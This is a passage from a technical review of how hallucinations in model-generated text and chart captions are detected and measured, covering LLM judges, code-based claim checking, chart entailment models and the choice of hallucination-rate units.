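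They first tried different prompts on 84 texts they had annotated themselves. The table shows the overlap F1 with their annotations and the average number of errors marked per text.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3: F1 | Llama 3.3: marks | DeepSeek-R1: F1 | DeepSeek-R1: marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt with detailed guidelines | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Without the detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
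| With five examples | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| With a request for step-by-step reasoning | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Without a reason for each mark | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

Only the guidelines helped both models. Without them, the judges marked more errors and agreed less with the researchers. Five examples helped Llama 3.3 but not DeepSeek-R1. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, cut the number of errors Llama 3.3 marked by two thirds. While reasoning, the model often found an argument for a wrong statement and then left the statement unmarked. Asking for a reason before each mark made little difference, although the 2024 study suggested otherwise. All the F1 scores are low, but the researchers' agreement with one another, measured on a different set of 12 texts, averaged only 0.44.

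In the main test, on 1,200 texts, the agreement of o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 with the crowdworkers mostly matched the agreement between human annotators. The researchers also checked 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% correct and another 9.2% partly correct. Of the reasoning models' marks, they judged 56.4% correct.

The 49.5% cannot be compared directly with the crowdworkers' 45%, because half of the models' marks came from another task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles, which was difficult for all the models. The models' accuracy on data-to-text generation alone was probably higher than 49.5%.

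Even when the models' marks were correct, humans had often not marked the same text. Only 24% of the text in these marks overlapped with a human mark of the same category, and 51% overlapped with a human mark of any category.

Judges often made incorrect marks by putting a real problem in the wrong category. They marked rounded numbers as misleading and subjective phrases, such as "long-lasting usage", as factual errors. Clearer guidelines could prevent many of these mistakes. Others are harder to fix, such as when a judge reported that wind speeds were missing from data that included them. GPT-4o sometimes marked a statement as an error but gave a reason that confirmed it was correct.

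The strongest argument for LLM judges was their price. Annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against about $500 with crowdworkers. Crowdworkers took 129 seconds per text, while o3-mini took 22 and Claude took nine. DeepSeek-R1, which ran on the researchers' own computers, took 228 seconds. Kasner and colleagues recommend testing any judge on a sample annotated by experts before relying on it. They also suggest having a model annotate the text first and a person correct the annotations.

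### Agreement with newer judges

Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which are newer but no longer the latest models. They compared the two judges on the output of 14 systems. The table gives the correlations, averaged over the five domains of Quintd-1.

| Category | Tokens | Errors per text | Average errors per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Not checkable | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
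| All errors | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Like human annotators, the judges agreed much more on averages for whole systems than on single texts. They agreed least about which words were misleading, with a correlation of 0.17.

Song and colleagues compared the judges with people on the 240 texts that three researchers had annotated. The averages below are calculated from the published counts for these texts. The last column shows how closely GPT-5.1 and the researchers agreed on the average number of errors for each of the four systems.

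| Domain | Researchers: errors per text | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Correlation, researchers and GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 2.44 | 4.25 | 5.96 | 0.94 |
| Health statistics | 1.46 | 2.02 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Phones | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| Wikidata entities | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| Ice hockey | 1.65 | 0.79 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 reliably reproduces the human ranking of systems. The five correlations support this, but each was calculated from only four systems. With four systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the five does.

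The error counts differ much more than one would expect from the correlations. GPT-5.1 found 74% more errors than the researchers did in the weather forecasts, but fewer than half as many in the ice hockey reports. Part of the excess may arise because Song and colleagues chose inputs partly by the errors GPT-5.1 had marked. The judges also used the categories differently. In the same 48 forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked seven misleading statements and Gemini-2.5-Pro marked 57. A judge's error count is therefore meaningful only when compared with other counts from the same judge, and even then the judge may be stricter in some experimental conditions than in others.

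### Checking statements by running code

A judge that reads a table has to count and compare in its head, so to speak, and can get the arithmetic wrong. Another approach is to have a language model translate each statement into a short program and let a computer run it on the data. Eurecom's entry in the 2021 shared task already turned claims into database queries, but it found few errors. Current models can write such code for a much wider range of statements. For the museum's false claim about rising attendance, the code could be:

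```python
def statement_3(table):
    # Attendance rose every year from 2021 to 2024.
    changes = table["visitors"].diff().dropna()
    return bool((changes > 0).all())
```

The program calculates changes of +11,500, +11,600 and −2,500. Since one of them is negative, it returns "False".

*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on statements with words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". These words have exact meanings, so a program can check the statements by counting rows. In "Most people over 70 are retired", *R* is the set of rows for people over 70 and *S* is the set of rows for retired people.

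```
All R are S:    every row in R is also in S
Some R are S:   |R ∩ S| ≥ 1
No R are S:     |R ∩ S| = 0
Most R are S:   |R ∩ S| > |R| / 2
```

GPT-5.5 invented 100 tables on subjects such as healthcare, sport and farming, each with 15 rows and five to ten columns. Four open-weight models then each wrote 20 statements about every table. Each model also wrote a Python function to test each of its own statements. It had only the column names at this stage, so it could not tailor the code to particular values. In one table, three of the six patients over 60 had cholesterol above 200, and the code correctly rejected the claim that "most" of them did.

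For each model, the researchers checked the verdicts by hand for 30 tables, or 600 statements. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model | True, according to people | True, according to the code | Agreement | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 46.7% | 79.7% | 90 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | 68.3% | 91.7% | 46 | 4 |
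| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.3% | 89.0% | 96.0% | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.5% | 94.3% | 97.5% | 14 | 1 |

The code from GPT-OSS 120B accepted only one of that model's 21 false statements. But it also rejected 14 true ones, so about two in five of its rejections were wrong. The code still reached 97.5% agreement because nearly all the statements were true.

Each model wrote its own checks, and weaker models wrote worse code as well as more false statements. The best and worst models were 40 percentage points apart according to the human check and 48 points apart according to the code. Using one strong model to write all the checks would remove this source of error. Some tables also dropped out because a model failed to produce usable statements or code. GPT-OSS 20B completed only 78 of the 100 tables, and its score could be too high if the missing tables were difficult.

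Most of the unexpected failures came from Llama 3.1 8B. Its code sometimes treated "most" as "all". For example, it rejected the claim that most employees had a rating of at least 4.0 because one had 3.8. It also mishandled "or", rejecting the statement that all players were guards, centres or forwards although every player in the table was one of these. In other cases, it found a row that proved a "there is at least one" statement but reported the row as a violation. At least eight wrong verdicts contradicted the model's own explanation that no row broke the rule.

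Better code would fix these mistakes, but some statements can't be completely translated into code. The museum's table has no column for buildings, so a program can confirm that attendance rose in 2023 but not that a new wing was the reason. If it tests only the claim about attendance, it will accept the whole sentence. Misleading statements will also pass, and someone has to choose a numerical limit for vague words such as "slightly". Eida and colleagues tested separate statements about small, tidy tables and left connected text and real-world tables to future work.

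Code can also fail because the table leaves something unstated. In *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, Onderková and Dušek studied this by having a language model, Qwen 3.5 35B, turn human-written claims about tables into queries in Prolog, a logic programming language. The system confirmed about 80% of the claims, up from 65% before it could match different names for the same thing, such as "mon" and "Monday".

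They then examined 20 of the claims the system had flagged for a possible missing assumption. Ten had failed because the query was wrong, and six because the claim contained a wrong name or value. Only four depended on something not stated in the table, for example that years BCE count backwards or that the last row is a total. Other claims depend on how the reader counts. One is that the racing driver Felice Bonetto drove two different cars, but the table lists a Maserati, an Alfa Romeo 159A and an Alfa Romeo 159M. It is true only if the two Alfa Romeos count as the same car.

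## Automatic checks against the chart

When the source is a chart image, an automatic checker must read the chart before checking the caption, and it can misread the chart just as the captioning model can. Some checkers compare the caption directly with the image. Others first convert the chart into a table, and still others redraw the chart from the caption and compare the two images.

### Training an entailment model on charts

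Huang and colleagues, who collected the CHOCOLATE labels, also built ChartVE, an entailment model whose premise is a chart image instead of text. To train it, they needed many sentences known to be true or false of a particular chart. No such collection existed, so they made one from other datasets.

For the true sentences, they used a program to turn each question and answer in ChartQA and PlotQA, two sets of questions about charts, into a statement. They also added the captions in VisText and Chart-to-Text, split into sentences. They then made false sentences in three ways, shown here with the museum chart.

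| Method | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a value or name for another from the same column of the table | In 2022 the museum had 52,700 visitors. | In 2022 the museum had 64,300 visitors. |
| Replace a trend word with its opposite | Attendance rose from 2021 to 2023. | Attendance fell from 2021 to 2023. |
| Take a sentence about a different chart | Attendance was highest in 2023. | Phone sales were highest in 2015. |

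This produced about 595,000 examples, including those set aside for testing. Huang and colleagues used them to fine-tune UniChart, one of the small captioning models in CHOCOLATE.

ChartVE's training data have three weaknesses. Many human-written captions in Chart-to-Text contain unsupported statements, so ChartVE learned to accept some sentences it should reject. The examples of outside content are also easy to reject because they concern a different subject, such as phone sales for a chart of museum visitors. A claim that attendance rose because of a new wing is harder to reject, since it concerns the right museum and year. None of the three methods deliberately produces errors of degree, such as "fell sharply" for a small fall.

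To check a sentence, ChartVE receives the image and the question "Does the image entail this statement?", followed by the sentence. The model computes a number for each possible next word, and the entailment score *s* compares the numbers for "yes" and "no".

```
s = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

caption score = the lowest s of any sentence in the caption
```

If the number for "yes" is 1 and the number for "no" is 2 for "Attendance rose every year from 2021 to 2024", the sentence scores 0.27. If the other four museum sentences score between 0.40 and 0.95, the caption also scores 0.27. Correcting the trend would raise the caption score only to 0.40, because the next-worst sentence would then determine it. The minimum is suited to checking whether a caption contains any error, but it is a poor measure of how many it contains. It also puts long captions at a disadvantage, since the model may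 mistakenly give a low score to a correct sentence, and each extra sentence adds another chance of this.

Huang and colleagues compared several checkers with the CHOCOLATE labels using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly a checker and people rank the captions. Tau is 1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Checker | Captions by GPT-4V and Bard | Captions by DePlot with GPT-4 | Captions by specialised models |
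|---|---|---|---|
| ChartVE | 0.178 | 0.091 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4V | 0.157 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Bard | −0.014 | 0.105 | 0.291 |
| DePlot with GPT-4 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0.214 |

All of these correlations are weak. ChartVE did best on captions from the vision-language models, but its lead over GPT-4V is too small to mean much in a sample of 395 captions. Given one correct and one incorrect caption from this group, ChartVE would score the correct one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its main advantage is that it is 64 times smaller than LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open vision-language model.

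Most of the checkers did better on captions from the specialised models, which often contained obvious errors such as nonsense. Errors by GPT-4V and Bard were harder to detect because a checker often had to work out a value from the axis. Huang and colleagues recommend using the best checker for each group of captions. This is sensible within a group, but the resulting scores can't be compared between groups.

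### Recovering the table first

ChaTS-Critic, the method of Krichene and colleagues, separates reading the chart from judging the sentence:

1. DePlot converts the chart image into a table.
2. The language model PaLM-2 reads the extracted table and one sentence, reasons step by step, and decides whether the table supports the sentence. It does this eight times.
3. The sentence passes if the average of the eight verdicts is above 0.75.
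4. The score of the summary is the share of its sentences that pass.

In one example, a summary of a chart about Polish companies during the pandemic stated that fixed costs rose for 19.8% of them. PaLM-2 found 9.9% in the extracted table, and the sentence scored 0.12. A person can inspect the table and an explanation along with this score, whereas ChartVE gives only a score.

Krichene and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ratings of summaries for 60 Statista charts. The last column shows the share of unsupported sentences that ChaTS-Critic rejected, calculated from their published numbers.

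| Source of the sentences | Supported, according to people | Verdicts that match people's | Unsupported sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 60% | 82% | 67% |
| PaLM-2 | 75% | 81% | 52% |
| PaLM-2, best of ten, chosen using the original table | 83% | 84% | 44% |
| PaLM-2, best of ten, chosen using the extracted table | 89% | 92% | 34% |

In the last row, ChaTS-Critic agreed with people on 92% of sentences, only slightly more than the 89% that a program would get by passing every sentence. It rejected only about a third of the unsupported sentences in that row. ChaTS-Critic was also used to choose these summaries from ten candidates, so the remaining errors were mostly ones it tends to miss. It is therefore a poor measure of any system that already uses it to filter output.

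It still agrees with people much better than the older measures do. For the PaLM-2 summaries in the second row, its correlation with human labels was 0.41, compared with 0.15 for BLEU. With a smaller version of PaLM-2, its agreement on the human-written references fell from 82% to 71%.

ChaTS-Critic also tends to reject complicated sentences, such as one that compares growth at two kinds of shop. When it chose the best of ten summaries, the share of sentences that people considered relevant fell from 69% to 59%. A model can therefore raise its score by writing simpler, less useful sentences.

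### How an extraction error spreads

A mistake in the extracted table can affect every sentence that depends on it. Suppose DePlot reads the museum's 2024 bar as 66,000 instead of 61,800, an error of about a fifth of the distance between two labels on the axis. If PaLM-2 then reasons perfectly, it reaches these verdicts.

| Sentence | With the correct table | With the misread table |
|---|---|---|
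| Attendance was highest in 2023, with 64,300 visitors. | Pass | Fail |
| In 2022 the museum had 57,200 visitors. | Fail | Fail |
| Attendance rose every year from 2021 to 2024. | Fail | Pass |
| Attendance rose in 2023 because the museum opened a new wing. | Fail | Fail |
| Attendance has grown by half since 2021. | Pass | Fail |

The summary's score falls only from 0.4 to 0.2, but three of the five verdicts change, and the only sentence that now passes is false. Krichene and colleagues report a real case with an Arabic chart. DePlot extracted the information in the wrong order, and the summary written from it was factually wrong. A checker that relied on the same table could not detect the error.

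Such errors had little effect on the Statista charts. When Krichene and colleagues replaced DePlot's tables with the original data, the F1 score changed by less than one percentage point. DePlot's rounding sometimes helped, because some of the original tables had more decimal places than a person could read from the chart.

But DePlot had learned from similar charts. On VisText, which redraws Statista data in a different style, Huang and colleagues scored its tables at only 16 out of 100 for similarity to the true ones. After further training on VisText, its tables scored 78. Part of the improvement may come from learning the expected table format, but researchers should still test table extraction on the kind of chart they want to check.

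Even with a perfect table, ChaTS-Critic cannot check a caption's claims about colours.

### Redrawing the chart from the caption

Lim and colleagues reasoned that a good caption should contain enough information to reproduce the chart. They first used this idea to check ChartCap, their dataset of 565,000 real charts with model-written captions. GPT-4o described the overall trends and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the exact values. Lim and colleagues chose this split because, in a trial on 100 charts, GPT-4o got only 68% of the detailed readings right, while Claude got 94% right. The captions average 231 words and usually list the axis ranges, the highest and lowest points and several other values.

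To verify captions for the test set, Claude wrote code to redraw each chart from its caption, and a person compared the result with the original. This took six seconds per caption instead of 145. In a trial on 100 captions, the procedure accepted no incorrect captions but rejected 10% of the correct ones. Rejecting some correct captions did little harm because 56,000 of the 68,000 captions remained.

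The Visual Consistency Score automates the comparison of the two pictures:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the caption and writes code to draw the chart. If the code fails, Claude receives the error message and tries again.
2. A computer runs the code to produce an image.
3. SigLIP2, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, processes the original and the redrawn chart.
4. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, is the score for that caption. The score for a model is the average over its captions.

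To validate the score, Lim and colleagues showed people pairs of captions and asked which was better in each of three respects. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each measure favoured the caption that people preferred. METEOR and BERTScore are reference-based measures that, unlike BLEU, allow for some differences in wording.

| Measure | More informative | More accurate | Fewer hallucinations |
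|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Consistency Score | 79.3% | 77.0% | 77.3% |
| METEOR | 70.3% | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| BERTScore | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| BLEU | 60.5% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| ROUGE | 55.3% | 55.7% | 57.0% |

The new score agrees with people most often, but each measure has nearly the same percentage in all three columns. People may have chosen the caption they liked better and then favoured it on every question. If so, the 77.3% agreement is weak evidence that the score detects hallucinations in particular.

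A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Lim and colleagues examined 100 captions, corrected the errors by hand and measured how much the score improved.

| Error | Captions affected | Increase in score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong maximum or minimum | 20% | 1.3% |
| Wrong information about an axis | 13% | 6.1% |
| Missing data series | 7% | 4.7% |

The most common error had the smallest effect. A missing series, which is a failure of coverage, had a much larger effect.

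In the museum example, the sentence "Attendance was highest in 2023, with 64,300 visitors" is true but gives the height of only one bar. Claude is instructed to leave out anything the caption does not specify, so the redrawn chart would have a single bar. But when the captions came from a model that wrote sparse ones, Claude made up data to fill the gaps in 4 of 100 cases. Either way, the redrawn chart would look quite different from the original, so a faithful sentence would get a low score.

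A long caption might cover all four years but wrongly give 57,200 for 2022. The redrawn chart would have one bar that is 9% too tall and otherwise look right. Adding a claim that the new wing caused the rise in 2023 may not change the chart, because a bar chart doesn't show causes.

In *ChartFI*, Wang and colleagues object that real descriptions usually summarise the main patterns and rarely contain enough detail to redraw a chart. The results for human-written captions support this objection. On the Pew charts, these captions scored 0.71, the lowest result in the comparison, while captions from a small model trained on ChartCap scored 0.81. Many Pew captions contain outside information, but length and detail must also affect the score. One human-written VisText caption correctly stated that British poultry prices had increased between 2005 and 2015, but the chart redrawn from it showed a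 simple rise and missed the decline after 2013. A high Visual Consistency Score is therefore evidence that a caption is detailed and mostly accurate, but a low score is not evidence of hallucination.

### Asking a vision-language model directly

The simplest check is to show a vision-language model the chart and the caption and ask it to find the errors. Wang and colleagues adopted this method for ChartFI after comparing it with more elaborate ones.

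Their benchmark contains much harder charts than VisText or Chart-to-Text. They collected 54,335 papers posted to a preprint server since January 2024 and accepted at leading venues, and extracted about 303,000 figures. Models and then people removed diagrams, simple charts and near-duplicates, and further checks on the accompanying text left 896 charts. Of these, 608 combine several plots in one figure. Heatmaps, which show values as colours in a grid, are the most common type, and 714 of the charts come from computer science. GPT-5.2 drafted a reference description of each chart, Gemini 3.0 Pro revised it using the text of the paper, and three of the researchers corrected it. A separate score for coverage uses these descriptions, but the faithfulness score does not.

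To choose a checker, Wang and colleagues compared four methods on the 938 labelled claims from 16 descriptions. The checker received either the original description or a list of separate claims extracted from it. It then either judged the text against the image or extracted the data from the image and wrote code to test the text.

Judging the full description directly against the image worked best, with an F1 of 0.91. It found 88% of the errors, while the method that used separate claims and code found 73%. Direct judging beat code whether the checker received the full description or separate claims.

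The museum's false claim that attendance rose every year suggests one reason. A judge that looks at the chart only has to detect that the last bar is shorter than the one before it. A program needs a numerical value for each bar, and the two bars differ by an eighth of the distance between two axis labels. Slight errors in the extracted values may therefore turn the fall into a rise.

Faulty logic in the code caused 20.3% of all wrong verdicts across the four methods. For example, one program tested whether points formed a cluster in a region by checking that the region contained at least one point. Other errors occurred because a model dropped words of degree when it split the description into claims.

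Krichene and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier, when they found that extracting the table first worked better than giving the chart image directly to a model. The two results are compatible, since vision-language models improved a great deal in between and the charts were very different. A simple Statista bar chart is much easier to turn into a table than a figure with several heatmaps.

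The evidence for direct judging comes from only 16 descriptions. Their 938 claims are not independent tests, because a judge that misreads one legend may get dozens of claims in the same description wrong. Direct judging may well be the best of the four methods for such charts, but a different set of 16 descriptions could give a noticeably different F1.

### ChartFI's score and its validation

Wang and colleagues use Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and calculate faithfulness from the number of wrong claims:

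```
Faithfulness = 1 − (wrong claims / all claims)
```

The museum text could be split into seven claims. The first sentence has two, that 2023 was the highest year and that the figure was 64,300. The fourth has two, that attendance rose in 2023 and that the new wing was the reason. The other three sentences have one each. If the judge finds the wrong number, the wrong trend and the unsupported cause, the score is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The misleading claim about growth by half counts as correct. The judge reads the full description, but the score still depends on how many claims a program splits the text into.

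A judge can miss some errors and still produce a reasonable score. An F1 of 0.91 with 88% of the errors found implies that about 94% of the judge's error marks are correct. If 20 of 100 claims are wrong, such a judge would find 17 or 18 of them and wrongly mark about one correct claim. The measured faithfulness would be about 0.81 instead of 0.80. The scores are reliable in this way only if the judge does about equally well on each model's texts.

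To validate the score, six experts rated 80 descriptions by seven models on a scale from 1 to 5, with one expert per description. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.809 with the automatic scores. Two experts who rated the same descriptions agreed only slightly more closely, with an average correlation of 0.857.

The validation supports using the judge's score to separate good models from poor ones, but not to rank two that are close together. It also doesn't show that the judge is nearly as good as an expert, because the figure for the experts comes from two pairs of people, and each pair had only six descriptions in common. With six items, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The figure of 0.809 is more reliable, but its plausible range is still roughly 0.71 to 0.88. The seven models also differed widely in quality, which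 makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

### How much depends on the judge

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a second judge, but only for their measure of how well a description uses expert knowledge. The faithfulness scores come only from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to the same family as Gemini 3 Flash, one of the seven models they evaluated.

An earlier experiment gives reason for caution about such cases. Huang and colleagues used several systems to correct the faulty captions in CHOCOLATE, including GPT-4V and a system of their own that recovered the table and used GPT-4 to rewrite the caption. They then used GPT-4V to judge the results. For captions that GPT-4V and Bard had written, it accepted 61% of its own corrections and 36% of the table-based system's. GPT-4V's bias toward its own corrections was strong enough to reverse the ranking, since human annotators who checked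 corrections for 90 charts from the whole dataset found about half as many errors in the table-based system's corrections as in GPT-4V's.

Small models vary even more as judges. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models with two to nine billion parameters. Each model chose the better of two captions or answers about a chart, and its choices were compared with those of two larger judges, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B. For VisText captions about trends and statistics, LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with GPT-4o 69% of the time and with LLaVA-Critic-70B 85% of the time. Qwen2-VL-2B agreed with GPT-4o only 2.5% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Such low figures arose mainly because some models did not answer in the required format, which counted as a wrong choice. The study also found that the order and length of the answers could influence the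 judges.

Some models can read the necessary information from a chart and still misjudge a claim about it. In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models claims from scientific papers with either a table or a chart of the same data. The models judged the claims better with the table, while people did well with both. In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in three of these models, using 162 claims to train and test a simple classifier that predicted the right verdict from a model's internal activity while it processed a chart. For InternVL3-8B with ordinary bar charts, the classifier was right 82.7% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 56.2% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test data to pick the best layer of the model. Even so, the gap suggests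 that the model had taken in useful information from the chart but did not use it in its answer.

Asking the model to describe the chart before judging it can help or hurt, depending on the model. When Kumar and colleagues tried this with bar charts, InternVL3-8B's F1 rose by 4.6 points, but that of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by 13.5. Anyone who uses a small open model as a judge should therefore test the exact model and prompt on charts with known errors, and supply the data table if there is one.

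## What a hallucination rate counts

After people or a program mark the errors in a set of texts, researchers usually summarize them as a single number, the hallucination rate. They count the errors, or the texts or sentences that contain one, and divide by some unit. Studies use different units, and changing the unit can reverse the ranking of two models.

### The rates in use

Six rates are common.

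```
Share of outputs with an error    =  outputs with at least one error / outputs
Share of sentences with an error  =  sentences with at least one error / sentences
Errors per output                 =  errors / outputs
Errors per 100 words              =  100 × errors / words
Share of words in an error        =  marked words / words
Share of wrong claims             =  wrong claims / claims
```

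The museum text has five sentences, 41 words and seven claims. Under Kasner and Dušek's scheme it has four errors.

| Rate | Museum text |
|---|---|
| Share of outputs with an error | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Share of sentences with an error | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Errors per output | 4 |
| Errors per 100 words | 9.8 |
| Share of words in an error | 15 of 41 (37%) |
| Share of wrong claims | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The share of outputs with an error matters most to someone who wants to publish texts without checking them, but it counts a text with one mistake the same as a text with ten. Errors per output better reflects how much an editor would have to fix, though it tends to rise with length. The other four rates adjust for length in some way. Huang and colleagues chose the share of sentences with an error for CHOCOLATE because the six systems they studied wrote captions of very different lengths.

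A model can lower its errors per 100 words by padding its text with empty phrases. Padding also lowers errors per token, and the number of tokens depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. The open models that Kasner and Dušek tested split numbers into single digits, so "57,200" is one word but at least five tokens.

### The Quintd-1 study

Kasner and Dušek published error counts, the share of outputs with errors and average lengths for the same texts, so several rates can be compared. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three open models with seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. The 500 test inputs covered five tasks, with 100 inputs per task. Each model wrote one text per input, for a total of 2,000 texts.

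Kasner and Dušek prepared the experiment on a separate set of 500 inputs. The models tended to mention identifiers and timestamps, so they removed those fields from the data. They also added missing units and shortened the longest inputs to about 8,000 tokens. All the models received the same prompt, which asked for one brief paragraph containing only facts that follow from the data. The prompt had no example texts because the long inputs left no room for them.

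Crowdworkers and GPT-4 each marked the errors in all 2,000 texts. The table gives the crowdworkers' results. The last column is the number of errors per output divided by the average length.

| Model | Tokens per output | Outputs with an error | Errors per output | Errors per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 83.8 | 85.6% | 3.18 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 114.9 | 81.2% | 3.85 | 3.4 |
| Zephyr | 98.0 | 75.6% | 2.58 | 2.6 |
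| GPT-3.5 | 84.9 | 60.6% | 1.39 | 1.6 |

Statements that contradicted the data were the most common type of error for every model, except in the Wikidata descriptions. There the open models averaged 1.01 uncheckable statements per text and 0.11 incorrect ones, probably because they were given few facts and added others. Kasner and Dušek concluded that the models made too many errors for practical use without further training. All four models are now old, but the rates are calculated the same way for newer ones.

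### A ranking that depends on the unit

GPT-3.5 is best and Zephyr second by every rate in the table, but the order of Llama 2 and Mistral depends on the rate. Llama 2 has errors in more of its outputs. Mistral makes more errors per output, but it also writes 37% more text and makes fewer errors per 100 tokens than Llama 2.

GPT-4's error annotations show the same reversal. It found errors in 94.0% of Llama 2's outputs and 93.0% of Mistral's. Mistral had more errors per output than Llama 2 (4.12 versus 3.90) but fewer per 100 tokens (3.6 versus 4.7). Its rate per 100 tokens was even slightly lower than Zephyr's, which was 3.7.

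The results for each task explain why the crowdworkers' rates disagree.

| Task | Llama 2: outputs with an error | Mistral: outputs with an error | Llama 2: errors per output | Mistral: errors per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 90% | 92% | 7.24 | 10.01 |
| Phones | 74% | 73% | 1.83 | 2.05 |
| Ice hockey | 89% | 88% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Health statistics | 88% | 86% | 2.27 | 3.18 |
| Wikidata entities | 87% | 67% | 1.89 | 1.33 |

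Mistral makes more errors per output than Llama 2, and more than four fifths of that gap comes from the weather forecasts. Llama 2 has the higher share of outputs with an error, but this gap comes mostly from the Wikidata descriptions, which account for 4.0 of the 4.4 percentage points. The weather forecasts hardly affect it, because nearly all of them had at least one error whichever model wrote them. Per 100 tokens, Mistral makes fewer errors than Llama 2 on every task except weather.

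In CHOCOLATE, the ranking of two models reverses more sharply when errors are counted by caption instead of by sentence. On the VisText charts, 37% of GPT-4V's sentences had a factual error, against 43% for the small specialised model UniChart. But 83% of GPT-4V's captions had an error, against 48% of UniChart's. GPT-4V's captions had more chances to contain an error because they averaged 5.7 sentences, while UniChart's averaged 1.6.

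Dividing the number of errors by a text's length does not fully remove the effect of length, because the error rate may rise as a text gets longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), 94.5% of the claims in biographies of about 100 words were correct, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. The model wrote these biographies from what it had learned in training, so the effect may be weaker when a model is given the data. Still, a fair comparison of two models should use texts of similar length.

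### From single claims to whole texts

If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of texts with at least one error depends on the number of claims *n*.

```
Share of texts with an error  =  1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose that 95% of a model's claims are correct and each text has 20 claims. Only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the texts will be free of error. To raise that share to 95%, the model could get only about one claim in 390 wrong.

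*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it on 230 financial requests. Depending on the combination, between 0.03% and 2.38% of the claims were hallucinations, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of the responses contained at least one.

Their definition of a hallucination is also narrow. A claim counts only if nothing the system retrieved or calculated supports it and outside evidence refutes it. Only 0.9% of GPT-6 Astra's responses contained hallucinations, but 14.78% of its claims were true and had no support in the material it had gathered. A study of faithfulness would count those unsupported claims as errors too.

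In the CHOCOLATE dataset of chart captions, annotators found errors in 51.9% of sentences, and captions averaged 4.5 sentences. If errors were independent and all captions had that length, about 96% of captions would contain an error, which is higher than the observed 82%.

Part of the difference arises because captions vary in length. Suppose each sentence independently has a 50% chance of being wrong. If two captions have five sentences each, each caption has a 97% chance of containing an error. If one has a single sentence and the other has nine, the chances are 50% and almost 100%, an average of 75%, even though the total number of sentences is the same.

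Errors also cluster, so some captions have many and others none. A model that misreads a legend may get every sentence about that line wrong, and some charts are harder than others. GPT-4V's captions for the Pew charts averaged 7.75 sentences, and 18% of the sentences were wrong. If errors were independent, about 79% of captions of that length would contain at least one. Only 50% did, and those averaged nearly three wrong sentences each.

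Differences in caption length cannot plausibly explain a gap this large. Even if half of GPT-4V's captions had one sentence and the rest had 14 or 15, independent errors would have left only 43% of captions free of error, not 50%. Most of the difference must come from errors clustering in the same captions. Because of this clustering, readers cannot reliably convert a published sentence rate into a caption rate, so a study should report both.

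### Coverage

A model can lower most of these rates by writing less. Huang and colleagues note that deleting every word of a caption would reduce its error rate to 0%.

Two of the weather forecasts in the Quintd-1 study show a milder form of the problem. The models had to write a five-day forecast for Niemegk, Germany. Llama 2 gave figures only for the first day, and the crowdworker marked one error. Mistral gave temperatures, rain and wind speeds for all five days, and the crowdworker marked 11. Neither the crowdworkers' instructions nor GPT-4's prompt treated omissions as errors, so the four missing days did not count against Llama 2.

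Training can produce the same effect. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) compares several models on WikiBio. An automatic labeller estimated the share of hallucinated words, and PARENT's recall term gives a rough measure of coverage.

| Model | Hallucinated words | Words per sentence | PARENT recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 4.20% | 13.8 | 45.0% |
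| Same network, suspect words removed from training texts | 0.74% | 12.0 | 42.5% |
| Network with separate parts for content and hallucination | 1.43% | 14.6 | 46.4% |

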